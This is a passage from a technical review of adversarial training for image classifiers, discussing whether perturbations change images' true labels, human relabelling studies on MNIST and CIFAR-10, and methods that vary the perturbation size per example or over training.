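The 21% may be slightly too high. The stated rule required at least 70% of people to agree on the new label, but the text of the 2019 paper reports only 14 such images out of 100. The higher figure probably includes every image whose most common answer changed, which is the rule both papers used to select images for testing models.

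The distances between images don't show how small a change can turn one digit into another. Yang and colleagues found that every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from every training image of another digit, but a person with an image editor could change the digit in most cases with a perturbation half that size. The program's results are also lower limits, since it changed the digit in only 37% of cases and the person did so in 88%.

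Tramèr and colleagues then gave the altered images to several models. The next table shows how often each model agreed with the new label, counting only images that people had relabelled. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) is another defence against adversarial examples, and its binary version first rounds each pixel to black or white.

| Model | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 51% |
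| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

The robust models kept the old label more often than the ordinary network did, and the usual scoring counts those answers as correct. The numbers are small, about 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. In the 2019 paper, a different ordinary network also agreed with people on none of the images at 0.3, so the difference at that size depends on which network is used.

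Better evidence comes from a series of networks adversarially trained with ε from 0 to 0.4. As ε rose, the networks agreed less with people on the altered images, and agreement was already lower than the ordinary network's when ε was below 0.1. Perturbations that small seldom change the digit an image shows, so incorrect labels copied from the original images are unlikely to explain the whole effect. Training a network to ignore small changes seems to make it less responsive to larger ones too.

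Zhang and colleagues proved in 2019 that their MNIST model gives the original label to at least 87% of test images under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that size, the model matched the original label for 96% and the label people gave for 63%. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people see a different digit in the altered image.

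### Why the damage does not appear in clean error

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at ε = 0.4 with a clean error of only 2%, even though many digits perturbed by that much may carry the wrong label. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this is possible because MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the altered digits never occur in the training or test set. A network can therefore learn the wrong answer for them without losing any clean accuracy.

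A classifier can rely on features that predict the label within MNIST but do not define the digit. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.4 can hardly change it, but handwritten 8s in general need not have many bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust.

They trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly and then perturbs the pixels, to discourage reliance on these features. Large values of ε became harder to learn, as expected if some of the copied labels were wrong. These networks agreed with people more often than before, but still less often than the ordinary network.

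Whether the true class of these digits has changed depends partly on how it is defined. Goodfellow and colleagues considered such attacks fair because rounding the pixels undoes them. Jacobsen and colleagues showed pairs of images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding, because the strokes that distinguish them are grey. The rounding classifier is wrong if faint strokes count as part of a digit, but right if only nearly white strokes count, as in the dataset. People's answers support counting faint strokes for most of the hand-altered images at 0.4, but for only about a quarter of those at 0.3.

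### Human accuracy on attacked photographs

The altered digits show that true-label flips are possible within ε, but not that an ordinary attack would produce them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined images produced by AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Three members of their research group and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that the network got wrong.

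The three people were correct about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was correct 44% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters identified the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, or about 2.8% of the test set, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, such as seeing a deer in a picture of a bird. These images come closest to being true-label flips. Most of the others were too unclear to classify, so their original label was doubtful but no other label was clearly right.

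Wrong labels can also enter training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the weaker, ten-step attack used in adversarial training. They did not measure how often this happens.

### The estimated ceiling on robust accuracy

If people would get all of the other 7,371 perturbed images right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues compared this with a forecast for neural networks. They trained networks of many sizes on various amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss with the formula

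L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms disappear as the network and dataset grow, leaving E. For synthetic images of perfect quality, they estimated E at 0.48, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into a robust accuracy of 90%. They concluded that more computing power cannot take networks past about 90%, and that invalid images are the reason.

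The close match between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecast extends far beyond the 74% that their best network reached. A second formula, which fitted more of their data, puts E at 0.52, and the same conversion gives 87%.

The human figure could be too high or too low. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean versions, which means that they also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. About 3 or 4 of the missing 9.5 percentage points would therefore be missing even without an attack. Some of the 7,371 images that the raters never saw may also have changed class while the network's prediction stayed the same. There were only three raters, all from the same group, so a larger study could give a different estimate.

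Measured robust accuracy can also exceed human accuracy, because a network is scored as correct for keeping the original label even when the perturbed image no longer fits it. Zhang and colleagues' MNIST model has a guaranteed score of 87% at a perturbation size where a person can change the true class of most digits. A CIFAR-10 network could score above 90% in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

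Changes to an image's true class explain only some of the errors that networks make today. Even for this network, people could still recognise the original class in 1,902 of the 2,629 failures. Other networks do worse. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% for its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100.

### Why attacks on robust networks alter visible features

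An attack changes the features a network relies on. If an ordinary network's boundary is tilted, the attack adds something that looks like noise. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such changes, so the attack has to alter patterns that small changes cannot easily erase, such as outlines and shading. People use many of the same patterns to recognize images. This reasoning extends the alignment argument for linear models to networks.

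*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) is the closest direct test. It found that small perturbations computed from adversarially trained networks could change which category people saw in a photograph, while those from ordinary networks could not. Similarly, Paiton and colleagues noticed that attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network added wheel-like shapes to boats, which the network then classified as cars.

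*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which a lecture audience saw two images perturbed at 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Most people took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model had. The two images were hand-picked, so the demonstration doesn't show how common this is.

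However, greater robustness does not always make a network classify images more like a person. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgements of 1,008 images with those of 17 highly robust ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time, well below the maximum of 86% to 88% set by the consistency of people's own answers. The more robust classifiers did not match people's judgements better.

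None of these studies tests Galloway and colleagues' claim directly. A direct test would use a series of models, each closer to the true boundary than the last, to perturb the same images at the same ε, and then have people label the results. The 2023 experiment compared robust networks with ordinary ones, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a single network, and the altered digits did not come from a network. Robustness is also a poor substitute for closeness to the true boundary. In *VanillaBench*, no robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a higher clean accuracy than an ordinary network of the same design.

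### Comparison by dataset and perturbation size

The table compares the largest ε that passes Yang and colleagues' test with what people saw. That ε is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes. A dash means these studies did not ask people. The CIFAR-10 results at 25/255 and 32/255 come from Sharif and colleagues (2018) and Tsipras and colleagues (2019), as Tramèr and colleagues describe them.

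| Dataset | ε | Largest ε that passes | What people saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 | – |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.37 | a new digit in 21% of images altered by program, 26% by hand |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.37 | a new digit in 37% of images altered by program, 88% by hand |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.106 | old label doubtful in 7% of test images, another class in about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25/255 (0.098) | 0.106 | perturbations reliably fooled people |
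| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 (0.125) | 0.106 | perturbations could blend one class into another |
| SVHN | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.047 | – |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 | – |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 percentages are not directly comparable, because the MNIST images were designed to change people's answers, while the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 were designed to fool a network. At 8/255, the usual size for CIFAR-10, a small minority of copied labels are wrong. At 32/255, wrong copied labels may be common, so they are a more plausible contributor to the 67% clean error that Shaeiri and colleagues measured at that size.

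Some researchers now consider the risk when they choose ε. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, keeps 8/255 for most datasets but uses 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images, to avoid changing the images' true labels.

Even a single perturbation size per dataset may be too coarse. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. In photographs, the size of the object also matters. They replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry using a change of Euclidean length 23.2, while a change of length 24.3 spread over the same photograph was almost invisible. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour rule could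 use it to classify every image correctly.

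## Choosing the perturbation size during training

If a fixed ε is too large for inputs near the true boundary, one remedy is to vary it. Galloway and colleagues proposed that ε should at least shrink during training, as learning rates usually do, and that it should depend on each example's distance from its class mean. They did not test either idea.

The reason to shrink ε during training is that the learned boundary's normal turns towards the true one, so a perturbation size that was harmless early on can later flip true labels.

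An example's distance from its class mean is a poor guide to how large a perturbation it can take without changing its true class, because it ignores which side of the mean the example is on. In the Gaussian example, each class mean is 2 from the boundary. Two examples from the same class might lie on the line through their class mean perpendicular to the boundary, one 0.5 from the boundary and the other 3.5. Both are 1.5 from the mean, but a perturbation of size 1 can change the true class of only the one closer to the boundary. Later methods use the distance to the learned boundary instead.

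### Raising or lowering ε over time

The schedules that researchers have tested instead increase ε during training. Ding, Sharma and colleagues explained in *MMA Training* (2018) why this should help at the start, when most examples are close to the boundary. When an update lowers an example's worst loss within ε, it raises a lower bound on the example's distance to the boundary if ε is smaller than that distance. If ε is larger, the update raises only an upper bound, and the boundary may move closer.

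If a linear classifier has weights of length 4 and a correctly classified example lies at distance 1 from the boundary, an attack with ε = 1.5 lowers y f(x) to 4 × (1 − 1.5) = −2. If an update then halves the length of the weights and reduces the distance to 0.8, the value under attack rises to 2 × (0.8 − 1.5) = −1.4, so the loss falls even though the boundary has moved closer to the example. With ε = 0.5, the value under attack starts at 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, and any update that raises it must keep the example more than 0.5 from the boundary.

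Ding and colleagues raised ε linearly from zero over 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. With a target of 24/255, the network's clean error was 42%, compared with 89% for a network trained at 24/255 from the start, which had learned almost nothing. But both networks had a robust error of 90% at 24/255, so the schedule improved clean accuracy without making the network robust at the target size. With targets of 8/255 and 16/255, where fixed-size training already worked, the schedule changed the errors by less than 2 percentage points. Shaeiri and colleagues had more success on MNIST, where they raised ε gradually to 0.4 and got a robust error of 9% at the full size.

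Raising ε during training helps the optimiser early on, whereas lowering it would reduce wrong labels later. Neither schedule should matter for logistic regression in the long run, because its loss is convex and only the final ε determines the boundary. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Galloway and colleagues trained normally for 50 epochs before starting adversarial training, so that the network could first learn to generate useful perturbations. This amounts to raising ε from zero to 8/255 in one step.

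### Three examples at different distances

A per-example perturbation size can start small and grow only for examples far enough from the boundary. Suppose we perturb each example as far as the learned boundary, but never by more than 1.5. The table compares this rule with a fixed ε of 1.5 for three correctly classified examples, using a linear classifier with weights of length 4.

| Distance before | Distance after, fixed ε | Loss | Per-example size | Distance after | Loss |
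|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 4.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.13 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

If the learned boundary matches the true one, the fixed-size perturbation moves the two closer examples into the other class but keeps their old labels. The per-example rule stops them at the boundary, where both classes are equally likely. This also limits their influence on the weights, and the closest example has about half the influence it has with the fixed size.

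However, the rule measures distance to the learned boundary, which may be tilted relative to the true one. An example 0.5 from the learned boundary could be 3 from the true boundary, so a perturbation of 1.5 would not change its true class and the original label would remain correct. The rule would still limit the perturbation to 0.5, because it treats an ambiguous input the same way as a clear one that the model handles badly.

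### Perturbing each example to the boundary

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues proposed, comes close to this rule. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Train on misclassified examples without perturbing them.
2. Attack each correctly classified example, starting from the size stored for it on the previous pass.
3. Search along the direction of the attack for the point where the prediction changes, and store the distance to that point as the new size.
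4. If the distance is below a limit d_max, train on that point with the original label, as well as on the clean image. Otherwise, use only the clean image.

The perturbation ends at the learned boundary, so it goes too far only if the search for the boundary is inaccurate. Ding and colleagues proved that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point, with a suitable step size, increases the example's distance from the boundary. The perturbation size stored for that example can then grow on the next pass through the training data.

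When a linear classifier correctly labels every example from two equally large classes and d_max is larger than every distance, the underlying objective is to maximise the average distance, ŵ·(μ₊ − μ₋)/2. This is largest when the weights point along the difference between the class averages. In the earlier 200-point example, the resulting boundary is 0.01° from the true one, whereas the largest-margin boundary is 89° from it. The objective does well there because the two exceptional points hardly affect the average. It would do worse on data where the class averages are a poor guide to the boundary.

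The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 under maximum-norm attacks. Ding and colleagues made 320 attempts per image against each network, using both repeated multi-step attacks on that network and perturbations made for the other networks, and counted an error if any attempt succeeded. TRADES is a fixed-size method that penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its perturbed version.

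| Training | Clean error | Robust error, 8/255 | Robust error, 16/255 | Robust error, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε = 8/255 | 15% | 54% | 88% | 98% |
| Fixed ε = 16/255 | 31% | 54% | 77% | 93% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 11% | 57% | 89% | 99% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 16% | 53% | 81% | 95% |
| TRADES | 15% | 47% | 82% | 96% |

MMA training still works when its limit on perturbation size, d_max, is very large. With a d_max of 32/255, the clean error was 16%, while a network trained with a fixed size of 24/255 did not learn. But TRADES had a much lower robust error at 8/255 with about the same clean error, so changing the loss helped more at that size than changing ε did. A gradient-free attack on the first 100 test images found no weaknesses in the MMA networks that the other attacks had missed.

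### Adjusting the size up and down

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) find each example's perturbation size by trial and error. They store a size εᵢ for each example i and update it once per epoch. If the network withstands an attack of size εᵢ + γ, where γ is a small constant, the size rises by γ. If it withstands only εᵢ, the size stays the same, and if it withstands neither, the size falls by γ. They then average the result with the previous value to smooth the changes.

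If an example stays at a constant distance from the boundary, its perturbation size settles close to that distance. On CIFAR, the first ten epochs use a fixed size, because the random predictions of an untrained network would otherwise shrink all the sizes. Misclassified examples stay unperturbed, as in MMA training.

The table compares this method with fixed-size training under 1,000-step attacks. The fixed training size was 16/255 on ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes. The ImageNet attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error, so the ImageNet errors are not comparable with the others.

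| Dataset and network | Attack size | Clean error, fixed | Clean error, adaptive | Robust error, fixed | Robust error, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 17% | 13% | 58% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 13% | 9% | 55% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 45% | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8/255 | 40% | 31% | 75% | 76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 49% | 37% | 51% | 45% |
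| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 49% | 37% | 64% | 77% |

Clean error fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Robust error changed little on CIFAR, but on ImageNet it rose by 13 points at the largest attack size. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive WideResNet did better than the fixed-size one when attacked directly, but worse on perturbations made for a separately trained copy, where its error was 42% rather than 37%. As expected, direct attacks were harder for both networks, but the gain in robustness did not extend to every attack.

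Balaji and colleagues also looked at which images received small perturbation sizes. Many were ambiguous, and a perturbation of 16/255 made them look like another class. Images with large sizes kept their appearance. The researchers judged this by eye and did not survey other people, but the pattern suggests that some small sizes reflect closeness to the true boundary.

### Softening the label along with the size

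*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts each example's perturbation size at zero and adds 0.005 whenever the network withstands an attack of the increased size, up to a limit of 8/255. If the network withstands every attack on an example, the size reaches the limit in seven passes. Because the size never shrinks, the perturbation can go well past the boundary if the boundary later moves closer to the example.

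They also argued that an example moved to the boundary should not keep its original label with full certainty, because the right answer there is an even split between the two classes. Their customised adversarial training therefore uses the target

(1 − cεᵢ) × original label + cεᵢ × random class probabilities

with c = 10. At 8/255, the original label gets a weight of 0.69 and the random probabilities get 0.31.

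This formula gives the softest labels to the wrong examples. In the three-example comparison, the input at distance 3 gets the softest label because it has the largest perturbation, although it ends up still 1.5 from the boundary on its own side. The input at distance 0.5 keeps the most certain label, even though its perturbation moves it exactly onto the boundary.

Cheng and colleagues reported much better results than anyone else at the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their WideResNet had a clean error of 6.5% and a robust error of 27% under a 20-step attack, compared with 13% and 47% for standard adversarial training. But the same WideResNet had a robust error of 38% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss. This gap suggests that the first attack was not finding the worst perturbations. Adding a term based on the Carlini–Wagner loss to the training reduced the error under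 the Carlini–Wagner attack to 28% but raised clean error to 10%.

Robustness improved greatly over standard training only when both the sizes and the labels were changed. Cheng and colleagues also noted that softened labels tend to help more against the first attack than against the Carlini–Wagner attack. They checked their results with attacks of up to 500 steps and with perturbations made for ordinary networks, neither of which reliably exposes gradient obfuscation. Their robust accuracy of 73% is about what Bartoldson and colleagues achieved four years later against the stronger AutoAttack, with the help of synthetic training data. Without a test similar to AutoAttack, the reported gain is weak evidence for per-example sizes.

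### Stopping the attack early

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps ε fixed but stops the attack soon after it succeeds. The usual attack takes a fixed number of steps, often ten. The paper's method, friendly adversarial training, checks the prediction after each step. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack takes τ more steps and stops, with τ usually between 0 and 3. If the prediction stays correct, the attack takes all its steps.

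With ε = 1.5, ten steps of 0.15 and τ = 0, the three examples at distances 0.5, 1 and 3 move by 0.6, 1.05 and 1.5. The two closer examples end just past the boundary. With τ = 3, those two move by 1.05 and 1.5, so the second gets the full perturbation again. Since τ counts steps, its effect depends on the step size, and the overshoot grows with ε if the step size does.

Zhang and colleagues want to avoid "cross-over mixture", in which perturbed examples end up among natural examples of another class. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its inner layers. The classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed after the full attack, and much less mixed after the early-stopped one. But mixing inside the network doesn't show that the images themselves had changed class.

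In tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fixed-size training failed when ε exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255. Friendly training kept working at larger sizes, though with τ = 3 its performance fell when ε exceeded 0.09. This agrees with the calculation, in which a larger τ lets the perturbation go further past the boundary.

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) later tested the method with stronger attacks, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and the gradient-based attack GAMA at 16/255. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

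| Training | Training ε | Clean error | Robust error, 8/255 | Robust error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 8/255 | 19% | 51% | 84% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 16% | 52% | 85% |
| Fixed size | 16/255 | 35% | 54% | 73% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 25% | 53% | 77% |

The improvement in clean error persisted and was larger at the larger training size, as expected if overshooting causes the damage. But the friendly network trained at 16/255 was less robust to perturbations of that size than the fixed-size network.

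Zhang and colleagues also reported that, for a larger network, raising the training perturbation size from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced robust error under a 20-step attack from 54% to 50%. In Addepalli and colleagues' tests, the same change did not reduce robust error at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' claim that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy is also too strong. The lowest clean error in their main comparisons was about 10%, while Balaji and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet had 4.5%.

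### Changing the target label

If a perturbation has changed what an image shows, another option is to keep the perturbation and change the label. People cannot relabel images during training, so Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own predictions. Their method raises ε gradually to 16/255. Below 12/255, it trains the network to give the perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of batch:

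- For ordinary attacks, the target is a mixture of the prediction for the clean image and the prediction for a version perturbed at least as strongly as the maximum training size.
- For attacks designed to preserve the image's appearance, the target is still the prediction for the clean image. These attacks raise the loss while keeping a measure of visual difference low.

For the same three examples, we can compute the mixed target as the equally weighted average of the linear classifier's predictions on the clean input and on the input perturbed by 1.5. The classifier gives the original class probabilities of 88%, 98% and nearly 100% on the clean inputs, and 2%, 12% and 99.8% on the perturbed ones. The targets for that class are therefore about 45%, 55% and 99.9%. Unlike customised training, this method softens the labels of the examples that crossed the boundary and leaves the distant example's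 label almost unchanged.

The method assumes that the network's prediction for a strongly perturbed image matches what a person would see. This is most plausible once the network is robust, which may be why the mixed targets start late in training. The assumption is also circular, because a network with a tilted boundary would soften labels that were still correct.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, the method reduced robust error under AutoAttack from 44% to 42% at 8/255 and from 77% to 73% at 16/255, with no change in clean error. The baseline was a strong version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. These gains are smaller than those reported for customised training, but they were measured with a much stronger test.

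Only part of the benefit comes from the labels. With ResNet-18, replacing the mixed target with the prediction for the clean image raised clean error by 1 percentage point and robust error at 8/255 by 0.8 points, but lowered robust error at 16/255 by 0.9 points. We would expect this pattern if some images change class at the larger size, because the scoring still counts the old label as correct. It could also mean that the mixed targets make the network slightly less robust.

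Addepalli and colleagues noticed that low-contrast images changed class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones did. Their method also had its greatest advantage on high-contrast images, where the class usually remained recognisable even under large perturbations. Contrast might therefore help choose the perturbation size for each example without relying on the learned boundary, although they used contrast only for evaluation.

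Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, change labels for a different reason. They found that adversarial training pushes the boundary further away than necessary in some directions, which hurts accuracy. To counter this, they add deliberately mislabelled "helper" examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula, which doubles the adversarial perturbation:

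x_helper = x + 2(x_adv − x)

The adversarial example, at distance ε from the image, keeps the image's label, while the helper, at 2ε, gets a different one. Training on both encourages a boundary between ε and 2ε from the image. This discourages the network from placing the boundary too far away, but it does not correct the label of an adversarial example that has crossed the true boundary. It can also create new label errors. With ε = 1.5, the helper for an input 5 units from the true boundary is still 2 units inside the original class but gets a different label.

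Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, reported the same pattern when they added helper examples that take little compute to generate to existing remedies for robust overfitting. According to *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), more examples end up with excessive distances as ε grows, especially those near the boundary, whose perturbed versions cross into the other class's region.

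### Weight decay as an alternative

Galloway and colleagues pointed out that scheduling ε or choosing it separately for each image adds settings to tune. They preferred weight decay partly because it usually has only one.

The argument extends the rescaling of the logistic loss to simple neural networks. If a network has l layers, no bias terms and units that output max(0, input), multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies its scores by λˡ. Halving the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its scores by 16. As in the linear case, this does not move the boundary but gives correctly classified images more influence on further training. The derivation leaves out normalisation layers, which are common in large image networks and cancel changes in the scale of the weights before them.

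One test of the idea used a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with 185,000 weights, about 0.4% as many as the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues. Under a 20-step maximum-norm attack, the small network with weight decay was more accurate than the WideResNet only when ε exceeded about 40/255. The accuracy of the small networks had already dropped to about 15% by 16/255, so both networks misclassified nearly every image when the small one took the lead. Perturbations of that size can also change what people see, which makes accuracy on the original labels hard to interpret.

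The comparison also does not separate weight decay from adversarial training, because the training procedure Galloway and colleagues describe for the small networks includes adversarial training at 8/255 for the last 200 of 250 epochs. A better test of weight decay compares the same small network with and without it. Below 16/255, weight decay usually improved robust accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by at most 6.8. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better.

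Weight decay looked stronger against changes that neither network had trained on. When Galloway and colleagues randomly swapped 26% of the pixel values in each image, the small network classified 63% of the images correctly and the WideResNet 32%. An attack that chose up to 1% of the values to change succeeded about equally often against both, at 27% for the small network and 28% for the WideResNet. The random-swap result supports their view that adversarial training can specialise in one kind of perturbation, but the networks also differed in size and design, which may have contributed to the gap.

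### Attackers who use larger perturbations

If a network trains on an image with only small perturbations, an attacker can still use larger ones on similar images at test time. The results above show higher robust error against such large perturbations. On ImageNet, instance-adaptive training raised robust error at 16/255 from 64% to 77%. Friendly training at 16/255 raised it from 73% to 77% on CIFAR-10, and MMA training with the largest limit had a robust error of 81% at that size, compared with 77% for training with a fixed size of 16/255.

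Misclassification-aware training (MART) responds to this concern by penalizing changes in prediction under attack more heavily when the network is less confident in the correct class of the clean image. In the published CIFAR-10 results that Cheng and colleagues collected, MART had a robust error of 41% at 8/255, compared with 47% for standard adversarial training, and a clean error of 16%, compared with 13%. It lowered robust error but raised clean error, roughly the opposite of instance-adaptive training.

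One reply to the objection is that some of the added robust errors are not mistakes. The usual scoring counts a network as wrong even when the perturbation changes the image's true class and the network's prediction changes to match. This must account for some of the added errors at 16/255 if images do change class at that size, but none of these studies measured how many.

Ding and colleagues' more practical reply was that defenders seldom know what perturbation size an attacker will use. Averaged over eight sizes from 4/255 to 32/255, MMA training with the largest limit had a robust error of 77.5%, compared with 76.8% for fixed-size training at 16/255. MMA training also had half the clean error. A defender who cares only about attacks at 16/255 would still choose the fixed size.

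A large fixed size also fails to protect many of the examples closest to the boundary. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean attacks. After fixed-size training with ε = 2.5, 38% of the images were misclassified or less than 0.05 from the boundary, compared with 20% after MMA training with a limit of 3.

Very few of those images can have been that close to the true boundary. A perturbation of 8/255 in the maximum norm can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7 on CIFAR-10, more than 30 times that distance. Even after attacks of that size, Bartoldson and colleagues' raters found the original label doubtful in only about 7% of test images. For most of the images near the learned boundary, the original label was therefore still correct, and the network had failed to fit them. MMA training probably helped these images by making the optimisation easier rather than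 by avoiding wrong labels, since few labels were wrong.
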